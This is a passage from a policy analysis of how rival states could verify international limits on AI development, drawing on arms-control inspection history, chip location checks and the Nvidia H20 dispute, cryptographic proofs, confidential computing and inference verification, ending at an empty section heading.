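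UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made more than 700 visits. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. In March 2003, the IAEA reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded that month. The search team they sent afterwards concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

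Iraq had destroyed many of its banned weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Hussein Kamel told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed them all, but few people believed him. An AI developer that deleted its training logs could likewise be unable to prove that it had followed the rules.

The 700 visits failed to persuade Washington partly because nobody knew how much a clean result was worth. Suppose officials were 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought that inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them if they existed. After a search that found nothing, the officials should still have been about 73% sure:

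(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 73%

If the inspectors' chance of success had been 95%, the answer would be 31%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a verifier needs to measure how often its inspectors miss something. The exercises with hidden data centres that Wasil and colleagues propose could measure that rate for AI.

### Who found what

| Case | First found by | Delay to discovery | Consequence |
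|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret enrichment, from about 1982 | An insider, then inspectors | About 9 years | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Iraq's biological weapons, from the mid-1980s | Inspectors using import records, then an insider | About 10 years | Iraq admitted to the weapons in 1995 |
| North Korea's false plutonium declaration, 1992 | Technical measurement by inspectors | Months | It refused further access and tested a bomb in 2006 |
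| Soviet biological weapons, under a treaty in force from 1975 | Insiders, after suspicions from intelligence | About 15 years | Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 |
| Iran's enrichment work, from 1985 | An exile group, probably with help from intelligence | About 17 years; 1 to 2 for the Natanz site | Security Council sanctions from 2006 |
| Iran's Fordow plant | Intelligence | About 2 to 3 years | More sanctions, then the 2015 agreement |
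| Syria's incomplete declaration, 2013 | Inspectors | Months to doubt it; more than 12 years to find the munitions | OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Intelligence | Up to 5 years | The INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Iraq's supposed weapons, 2002–03 | Intelligence, wrongly | No violation existed | Invasion |

Inspectors were good at showing that a declaration was false, sometimes within months, but they rarely found a secret site unless an insider or an intelligence service told them where to look.

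### Reforms after the failures

In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites and use intelligence from member states. The agency also began asking governments to submit a plant's design as soon as they decided to build it. According to the IAEA, Iran stopped applying the design rule in February 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full inspection agreement that does not apply it.

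The larger reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and take samples there. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 but has not ratified it, and has applied it only at times, most recently in a period that ended in February 2021. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot credibly assure anyone that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities.

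The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. It gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, so up to five days can pass between notice and access. The convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

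No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, even though members have accused one another of serious violations. A government that demands an inspection risks looking foolish if inspectors find nothing, may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and can expect a demand in return. Governments would be just as reluctant to request the surprise visits to data centres proposed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and elsewhere. An AI agreement could make short-notice visits routine, with a fixed number each year, so that asking for one would not be an accusation.

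Negotiators began trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. The objection applies at least as strongly to data centres.

### What carries over to AI

Inspectors caught North Korea and Iran partly because nuclear work leaves particles behind, and laboratories can analyse specks that weigh far less than a billionth of a gram. Computing has no known equivalent. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like one that has not, and once the owner wipes the memory and disks, no residue is left to swab. The chips and power supply would still be there after the five days a challenge inspection allows, but the evidence of what the chips did could disappear in hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets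 the inspected state log off its computers to protect its secrets.

The verifier therefore has to arrange its evidence in advance. Commitments and network taps could reveal past computing as americium revealed past plutonium separation, but only if they are running when the violation takes place. This is a reason to fund recording equipment early, even before researchers have settled how to analyse the records. Outsiders hold some records that a state would find hard to erase, such as foreign suppliers' invoices. Electricity records could also help. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared energy use with reported growth to question China's economic figures.

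Large data centres are easier to find than many weapons sites. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which use little electricity and fit inside a mountain. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need about as much power as Tarmiya and would have to get rid of the heat. Tarmiya escaped notice, but commercial satellites are much better now, and the IAEA routinely uses their images to plan inspections. Concealment is weak evidence of cheating, though, because a state may be hiding a site for fear of attack. Eslami says Iran built underground sites for that reason, and the strikes on declared facilities may make other governments less willing to declare theirs.

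Verified destruction, one of arms control's best methods, doesn't work for software because software can be copied. After the OPCW confirmed that contractors had destroyed a tonne of Syria's chemicals, nobody could use that tonne again. But a state could delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. An agreement to destroy dangerous models would therefore be close to unverifiable, but inspectors can count the chips needed to run them at scale, as they counted missiles under the INF Treaty.

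Slow enforcement is the most discouraging part of the comparison. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council 15 months after finding it in breach. At the estimated pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given AI ability would fall to about a quarter of its original level in 15 months, and a developer could finish a large training run well within that time. If a year of diplomacy followed the detection of an AI violation, the response would often come too late to prevent anything.

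Some of the delay comes from arguing about what a refusal means. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation, and that states could presume a refusal hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is harder to apply in a case like Iran's, because a government whose sites have been bombed can give other reasons for keeping inspectors out. The parties could still agree in advance on the first response to a refusal, such as immediately pausing the cluster, so that it would not depend on a vote that one of their allies can block.

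## Which methods rival states would accept

Governments have to agree to a verification method before it can detect violations, and their criteria will differ from an engineer's. The prover will worry about what a rival could learn or control through the equipment, and the verifier about whether the prover could have tampered with it.

| Method | Who builds it | Who can check it | What leaks if it fails | What it costs in sovereignty |
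|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proofs | Software teams in any country, plus the makers of the devices that record the hashes | Anyone can read the software and run it again | Usually nothing, though false proofs would pass; a flaw in the secrecy could expose weights or data | Little, since the prover keeps its data and only has to answer challenges |
| On-chip mechanisms | The chip's designer and factory, mostly American and Taiwanese firms | The makers; outsiders can take samples apart but cannot fully check an AI chip | Keys that allow false reports and, at worst, data on the chip | Little if the chip only reports; a great deal if a foreign licence can stop it |
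| Taps with recomputation | Each side builds its own devices, and both use simple parts such as splitters | Both sides can check the simple parts; each trusts only its own computers | Weights, training data and users' messages | Foreign equipment, and probably foreign guards, in sensitive data centres |
| Inspectors | Nobody, apart from portable instruments | The host can watch the inspectors, and the verifier can question them afterwards | Whatever they see, such as locations, layouts and staff | Foreign officials on the state's territory, sometimes at short notice |

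A forged report does limited damage because the verifier can demand better evidence once it discovers the forgery, but the theft of model weights can't be undone. A prover will therefore judge a method mostly by the worst leak it could allow. This counts against taps with recomputation, even though both sides can check many of the parts.

The United States and China probably wouldn't rank the methods in the same order. American companies have the leading models, so the United States would lose more from a leak in the sealed room. China has relied heavily on chips designed in America, so it has more to fear from a mechanism whose keys an American company holds. A dispute in 2025 showed how strongly Chinese regulators could react to that possibility.

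### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after American export rules barred its stronger chips. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences.

Meanwhile, American politicians were discussing how to track exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that a White House plan in July called for the government to explore location checks on advanced AI chips.

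On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 and to submit documents. It cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

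Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next day a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded convincing proof. On 5 August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued against building such controls into chips at all, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

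Nvidia had no good way to prove its denial, because nobody outside the company could examine tens of billions of transistors and confirm that none had a hidden purpose. A verifier would have the same difficulty with any mechanism inside a complex chip.

The regulator's questions were followed by a series of restrictions:

- In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia then told suppliers to pause production.
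- In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.
- In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.
- In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. By late 2026 the company had stopped selling it there, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

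China probably had motives besides fear of a backdoor. It also wants to support its own chip makers. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that America wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology, and the *Financial Times* reported that this offended Chinese leaders. The dispute shows that a tracking function under American control gives Chinese officials a ready reason to reject a chip. It doesn't show that they would reject a mechanism that both countries controlled, because nobody had offered one.

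### Location checks in American law

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

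Accounts of what the Chip Security Act requires differ. ZDNet Korea describes the March version as light regulation that did not require companies to adopt location tracking or remote shutdown and let them count existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a release from the House committee on China, lists location verification among the act's main provisions. According to Eastland, the later text would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This may explain the difference, since a company might be able to comply by keeping track of its stock.

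Nvidia is going further than the law requires. It once belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software presented as optional that checks the identity and location of its chips. Around the start of December 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software. Nvidia would use it to verify chips during audits by the US export-control agency. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also inspect some equipment in person.

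### How export control can spoil a mechanism for a treaty

A treaty could in principle use the same location check and send the result to both governments instead of one, but some features of the export-control version would make it hard to adapt.

This method lets American officials look for chips in China but gives Chinese officials no information about chips in Texas. The attestation keys are also held by an American company that must obey American law. A treaty version would need new keys under joint control, and Chinese engineers would have to satisfy themselves that no copy of the old keys still worked.

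Smuggled chips create a second difficulty. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. If a Chinese data centre declared smuggled chips to a treaty inspectorate, it would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. Unless the treaty included an amnesty, the data centre's owners would have a strong reason to omit those chips, making the declaration false from the start even if no forbidden training had taken place.

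Export controls also reduce the number of chips that an American mechanism could cover. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. If Chinese developers move to domestic chips, as their government wants, the United States would have to rely on mechanisms built by Chinese firms, and the problem the table lists for on-chip mechanisms would apply to both countries. Petrie and colleagues argue that changing a few designs would cover most computing, but that coverage would then require Chinese chip makers to cooperate too.

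Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software went from optional to compulsory for some customers within about a year, which will make promises about future chips less credible. A government that accepts a report-only chip has to consider whether a later firmware update could add a licence requirement or an off-switch.

Export control can help verification, because it pays for engineering that treaty funders could not afford, and wide use will reveal faults that a laboratory would miss. But a funder who wants a device that China might accept should keep it separate from the export-control programme from the beginning, publish its design, leave out any means of stopping the chip, and give both sides control of the keys. This would be easier with a device on the network card or outside the server than with a function inside Nvidia's own chips.

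### How the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

China's present attitude may not be permanent. For decades the Soviet Union treated foreign inspection as spying. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries photograph each other's military sites from the air, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dismissed the idea as espionage. In the early 1960s, negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections, as the Soviet side offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside, and underground tests continued.

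Mikhail Gorbachev changed this policy after he took power in 1985. In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises on its territory. The INF Treaty, which he signed with President Reagan in December 1987, went much further. Each country could inspect the other's missile bases and station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah.

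American negotiators proposed inspecting any suspicious site, including private ones. When the Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence companies worried about what Soviet inspectors would see, and the United States dropped the demand. American AI companies could react the same way if China ever accepted inspections, because they would have to admit Chinese engineers to buildings that hold their most valuable models.

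The two sides also argued over an X-ray machine that the Americans installed at Votkinsk to tell whether a closed canister held a banned missile or a permitted one of similar shape. The machine was not ready until early 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect. That March, Soviet officials let some missiles leave without a scan during a dispute over how the Americans would operate it.

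Acceptance came from a change of leadership and policy, which research funding cannot bring about. Funders can learn more from the delay at Votkinsk, because a government may change its policy faster than engineers can finish the equipment.

### Instruments that neither side trusted

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how inspectors could verify nuclear material from dismantled weapons. The inspectors had to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without taking a detailed measurement of its radiation, which would have revealed too much about the weapon's design.

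The solution was an information barrier. Detectors measure the radiation inside a closed system, and a computer uses the readings to check a few agreed properties: whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeds a threshold. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each.

The state that owned the plutonium feared that a foreign-built device would secretly record the full measurement. The inspectors feared that a device built by the owner would show a pass whatever it measured. Engineers call the owner's assurance "certification" and the inspectors' assurance "authentication", and improving one can weaken the other. For example, an inspector who opens the device to authenticate it could plant something inside, so the owner would have to certify it again.

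Random selection eases the conflict. Suppose the owner builds ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one for use and three to take apart in their own laboratory, and the owner never lets the device in use leave the site. If the owner has doctored k of the ten, the chance that a doctored device goes into use while the other three look clean is

(k/10) × C(10 − k, 3) / C(9, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three devices from n. The owner's best choice is to doctor two. That gives it about a 13% chance of success and a 53% chance that the inspectors find a doctored device. Building more devices and taking more of them apart would lower its chances further.

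By 2002, when the initiative ended, its participants had demonstrated working equipment and largely drafted a model agreement. Neither country ever put material under it, because political interest had faded in both.

The same procedure suits optical splitters, taps and a simple guarantee processor better than AI chips, because inspectors who open an AI chip may not notice that it has been altered. Verifying AI also requires a more complicated result than pass or fail. Checking three fixed properties was enough for plutonium, but an AI verifier may need new rules as developers change their methods, and each new rule gives the prover a reason to certify the device again. Rival states will find it easier to agree on a verifier that checks only a few simple rules, such as a compute limit, than on one that searches text for forbidden uses.

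### How neutral is cryptography?

A good argument for cryptographic proofs is that nobody owns mathematics. A Chinese engineer can check a proof from an American laboratory without American hardware. But before anyone can produce a proof, the two sides have to agree on several matters that mathematics doesn't settle.

Rival states would have to agree on the public checker's code because it contains the treaty's definitions. Whoever writes it must decide whether a limit on training counts failed runs, the computing used to produce artificial training data, or later reinforcement learning. Lawyers would argue over these choices in any treaty, but here a programming detail could settle them without the negotiators noticing. Each side could write its own version of the software and compare results, which would expose many mistakes.

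American agencies use the SHA-2 family of hash functions, while China has its own standard, SM3. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute began seeking new algorithms to resist quantum computers, although the US agency NIST had published its own six months earlier. Dual_EC gives China good reason to be suspicious of American standards. The prover could hash every record with both SHA-2 and SM3, and would then have to defeat both to substitute a false record. This protects the verifier better than the prover, because a leak through either function would still expose the prover's data.

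The two sides also have to agree on a source of random numbers for choosing samples. If the prover derived the choice from a hash of its own records, it could keep changing trivial details until it got a favourable sample. If each sample had a 95% chance of catching it, this would take about 20 attempts on average. The verifier could pick the samples itself, but other states might then suspect it of knowing in advance where to look. NIST publishes fresh random numbers every minute, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust an American agency's numbers.

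Cankaya and colleagues' gateway uses a better method, which combines numbers that both sides committed to beforehand. The side that reveals its number second can see the result first and refuse to continue, so the treaty would have to count a refusal as a failed check.

Some proof systems also need random numbers at the start. In a setup ceremony, several parties each generate a secret, use it to help build the public parameters and then destroy it. Anyone who held all the secrets could forge proofs, so the ceremony is safe as long as at least one party destroys its secret. Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016, had six participants. Two rival states could easily run one, since each would trust itself to destroy its own secret. A third state would have to take part too, or believe that the two had not colluded. Newer systems based on hashes avoid this step.

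Finally, a proof needs witnesses to watch the taps being installed and confirm that no other cable leaves the building. The two governments would have to decide who the witnesses are, what nationality they hold and whether they can return unannounced. INF negotiators faced much the same questions.

Cryptography is therefore more politically neutral than the alternatives, though not completely neutral. Both sides can examine nearly everything they have to agree on without exposing secrets, whereas examining a chip's internal design or admitting an inspector could expose them. American and Chinese researchers could start work on the hash functions and definitions now, since neither requires access to a data centre.

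### What officials and experts have said

Neither the US nor China has proposed a system for verifying limits on AI. China assigns AI to the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. In Washington, responsibility is spread across several agencies. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that people must stay in charge of weapons. China also objects to other countries using AI safety as an excuse to block access to technology, while Trump has warned that broad limits could help China get ahead.

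The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an official dialogue with China on AI and called greater transparency between the two countries essential. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks would not cover chip export controls, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Those controls have done more than any other policy to make China distrust mechanisms in American chips.

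The same Reuters report describes proposals by two members of an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Both appear in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which pairs an American view with a Chinese one. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed protecting power grids, banks and hospitals, setting up a military hotline for AI incidents, and banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different practices.

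Reuters called these safeguards "nuclear-style", but its report mentions no inspectors, monitoring equipment or checks on chips, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Their central rule would also be very hard to verify. A tap can help show which model ran, but not whether an officer read its advice before approving an attack. The records that might show this are on military networks that neither country would open to the other.

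In a policy brief, Jiang (2026) described mutual trust in cybersecurity as very low and noted that the recommendations of an earlier expert dialogue on cyberattacks and nuclear command had not been reflected in policy. Part of the problem is that some past agreements depended on motives. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of" helping their companies, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* observes that neither trusts the other to judge intent. This favours rules about things a verifier can count, such as chips and computing power, over rules about what an AI system is for.

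American experts disagree about whether to seek limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants an eventual agreement to place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this approach treats the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation. On the Chinese side, Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, called for transparency, predictability and red lines that both countries recognise. None of these positions requires a particular verification method, so they give a funder little evidence of which one officials would choose.

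All of the methods would need a working hotline, because when a hash fails to match, the verifier needs a quick explanation from someone with the authority to give one. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalled that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in 2023, and thought a reply in a crisis might take days because officials wait for the top leadership. An agreement could name the people who answer technical queries and let them hand over agreed records without waiting for approval.

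Unofficial cooperation sometimes comes before official agreement. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up earthquake sensors near each other's nuclear test sites. By July, privately funded American scientists were taking measurements near the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, two months before the Soviet government first accepted official inspections of its military exercises. In a comparable AI project, an American and a Chinese university could each build ten simple taps, exchange some at random and try to find each other's hidden changes. The project would cost little, involve no secret models and show whether engineers from the two countries could agree that a device had not been tampered with.

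## What commercial demand has and has not matured

Some parts of verification already have paying customers. Blockchain companies pay for faster proofs, and cloud companies sell computing that keeps customers' data encrypted. Other work, such as an exchange of taps between two universities, would need a grant because neither side could sell the result. A funder could leave the commercial technologies to companies and spend only on what nobody will buy. Ammann and Dalrymple make a similar argument for public funding of verification hardware, because private companies tend to undersupply goods such as public safety and cybersecurity. This approach works only if the products that companies develop would also serve a treaty.

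### Faster proofs for Ethereum

Ethereum, a public blockchain, adds a block of transactions to its record every 12 seconds. Its validators, the computers that approve each block, check it by re-running all its transactions, so a block can hold only as much as an ordinary validator can re-run in time. If one machine proved that the block was correct, the others could check the short proof instead, and blocks could hold more.

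In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds the network's development, asked companies for software that could prove 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that cost at most $100,000 and drew at most 10 kilowatts, so that people could run it at home (Gold 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*). It also asked for open code, small proofs and 128 bits of security, meaning that forging a proof should take about 2^128 steps.

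Early systems for proving Ethereum blocks were fast but expensive to run. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* reports proving 93% of blocks in under 12 seconds. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin noted that the result was for average blocks, not the hardest ones, and that the system drew nearly 100 kilowatts. A competitor, RISC Zero, projected a proving time of 9.25 seconds on about $120,000 of hardware but had not yet measured it.

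Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reported in December that within nine months the time to prove a block had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost had fallen 45-fold. On the hardware Gold specified, the best systems proved 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds. By July 2026, the company Axiom could prove a block in 5.0 seconds on average, and 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds, using four consumer graphics cards, according to Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*. The cards would cost about $8,000 at their launch price of $1,999 each, and the electricity for an average block would cost well under a cent. These are Axiom's own figures for a preview version with 100 bits of security, which the company says should not be used in production.

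Private investors paid for much of this. In 2023 and 2024, Succinct, RISC Zero and Axiom announced funding rounds of $55 million, $40 million and $20 million. The total is almost four times the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple want for verification hardware.

Ethereum does not yet rely on the proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports that proofs took six to seven seconds in an October 2026 trial on one of Ethereum's test networks, but validators were still running the ordinary software. The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026) reports that Buterin expects proofs to take over after an upgrade planned for 2027.

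Commercial use has also exposed weaknesses in these proof systems. Many relied on unproven mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers disproved in 2025. Kadianakis warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forging a proof about a million times easier. The foundation responded with a common tool for estimating security and a deadline of the end of 2026 for systems to reach 128 bits without relying on conjectures. A treaty proof system built on the same conjectures would have had the same weakness, and verification funders paid nothing for the correction.

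### What carries over to neural networks

The gains apply most directly to the training blueprint of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, because its public checker runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, the kind of software that Ethereum's suppliers compete to speed up.

Proving a whole run of a language model differs from proving an Ethereum block. The block is an ordinary program that works on whole numbers, while the model consists mostly of huge matrix multiplications. Xia and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion weights performs about 10^13 multiplications and additions to read 2,048 tokens, whereas the largest general tests of proving hardware they reviewed had about 10^9 equations.

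The hardware also speeds up the wrong steps. Most provers for large language models rely on sumcheck and lookup tables. Nine of the 20 accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed mainly speed up two other operations, which older proof systems use heavily, and none is built around lookups. Making one step faster helps only as much as that step's share of the work allows. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

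1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on 2,048 tokens, opening the commitments took 25.5% of the proving time. Hardware that did this ten times faster would make the whole proof only 1.3 times faster. Recomputing the model in finite-field arithmetic took another 44%, and only one of the 20 accelerators speeds up that step. One published system made sumcheck about eight times faster, but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

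AI companies' own chips may be more useful than dedicated proof hardware, because proof systems change so often that a dedicated chip could be obsolete before it ships. TensorZKP, a 2026 system, runs the cryptography on the circuits that graphics chips use for AI, and its developers report a 36-fold gain over ordinary graphics-chip code.

Ethereum also has little need for secrecy, because its transactions are public. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that blockchain developers often say "zero-knowledge" when they only mean that a proof is short. Apart from privacy coins such as Zcash, commercial users mostly test whether someone can forge a proof. A treaty prover would worry at least as much about a proof leaking its model weights, and fewer commercial users test for such leaks.

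### Who buys confidential computing

Confidential computing has buyers other than cloud customers who want to keep their data from the operator's staff. Trusted hardware now helps assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks, according to the same survey.

Consumer AI has added a source of demand. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Meta and Google followed with similar services in 2025. All three process users' requests on servers that the companies say they cannot see inside. Apple's precautions come closest to what a treaty would need. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server reaches the data centre. But Apple designs the chips, owns the building and chose the observer.

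Customers of all these services still assume that the company running the servers will not physically tamper with thousands of them, because it would lose its business if anyone found out. In the hardest treaty case, the operator works for a state that has decided to risk being caught.

Size is a second limit. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current products are typically unsuitable for large training runs or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Cloud customers may well pay to remove this limit, so a treaty funder can probably wait for them.

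### Checking which model answered

The workshop's participants thought it was feasible and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. Developers want to know that no insider or intruder has tampered with their models, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for.

Anthropic has publicly reported the most progress. In October 2026 it described a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has caught one harmless fault. A treaty verifier would need to know the error rate, but Anthropic did not say how many tokens it had checked, so the rate can't be calculated. The company now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks several methods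 could give enough assurance.

This suits Anthropic's aim of keeping out intruders, but a verifier who suspected Anthropic could not rely on it, because a company that holds its own signing keys can sign anything.

A start-up's product goes a step further by letting outsiders check the operator. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a service for trading bots, prediction markets and other uses in which a wrong answer can cost money:

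1. The operator runs the model with software that gives identical results every time on one type of chip.
2. It signs the request and the answer, encrypts them and publishes the encrypted record.
3. For a limited period, anyone can challenge the answer.
4. A committee of other operators then decrypts the record inside TEEs, reruns the model and compares the two answers byte by byte.
5. Unless at least two-thirds of the committee confirm the answer, the operator loses money it deposited beforehand.

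This closely resembles the recording and rerunning in Cankaya's design, so customers are already paying for some of the engineering that design needs. But the service assumes that TEEs are sound and that the owners of at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest. A state could break the first assumption with the attacks that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated. Losing a deposit would also hardly deter a state, since it would compare that loss with the value of a lead in AI.

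Proof systems developed for customers can also leave a gap that matters only for treaties. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the provider chooses weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the provider ran those weights. A customer may notice the lower quality, but a treaty verifier adding up the declared work would count far more computing than the chips did, and the prover could use the spare capacity for a secret job.

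### Where nobody is buying

| Technology | Who pays for it now | Whom the buyer fears | What a treaty needs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short proofs of ordinary programs | Blockchain companies | Thieves who forge transactions | Secrecy, and floating-point arithmetic |
| Confidential computing | Cloud customers, consumer AI services | Hackers and the operator's staff | Resistance to the building's owner, backed by a state |
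| Inference verification | AI developers, trading services | Intruders, dishonest providers | Evidence against the developer itself |
| Location checks | Chip makers, under pressure from export controls | Smugglers | Results and keys shared by both sides |
| Proofs of pre-training | Research funders | None | Almost everything |
| Taps that both sides trust | Research funders | None | Working devices at full speed |
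| Trials of inspections and interviews | Almost nobody | None | Measured rates of success |

Proofs of training lack a market because a developer usually trains its main models for itself. Retraining is an exception, since a company that pays a provider to do it may want to know that the provider used all the company's data. One system cited by Xia and colleagues records intermediate results during retraining and reruns a sample in trusted hardware. This slows training by 11% to 36%. A customer might accept that for a small job, but few developers would for a $100 million run unless a government required it.

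Network taps have the same problem. Xia and colleagues know of no published design that commits to a model's numbers as they cross the network. Network engineers buy taps to find faults in their own systems and have no reason to pay for one that a foreign government could trust.

Protection against states looks more promising, because AI companies fear that states will steal their weights. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres, as it builds more of its own. But developers buy locks and guards to keep strangers out, while a treaty verifier needs equipment that still reports correctly when the developer controls the building. Even defensive security has been set aside for other work. When Anthropic tested an isolated environment for its most sensitive work, it focused on the loss of productivity and did not prioritise matching physical protection.

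### Export control as a customer

Export control is the only existing source of demand where the chip's owner is the suspect. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that the United States could export chips widely and still limit how buyers use them if the chips had built-in verification and tamper protection. Chip makers would then have a commercial reason to add these features, because they could sell to countries now closed to them. Nvidia's location checks have already reached customers this way.

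The H20 dispute suggests that a mechanism built for one government would be hard to bring into a treaty. A funder could still reuse the tests and the tamper-evident seals, which work the same way no matter who reads the result.

Ammann and Dalrymple compare verification hardware to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove a car's mileage. Some sellers learned to wind odometers back, and the US Congress made this a federal offence in 1972. Buyers could rely on odometers partly because the state punished tampering, but this doesn't help if the state itself is cheating.

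### Where a small grant adds most

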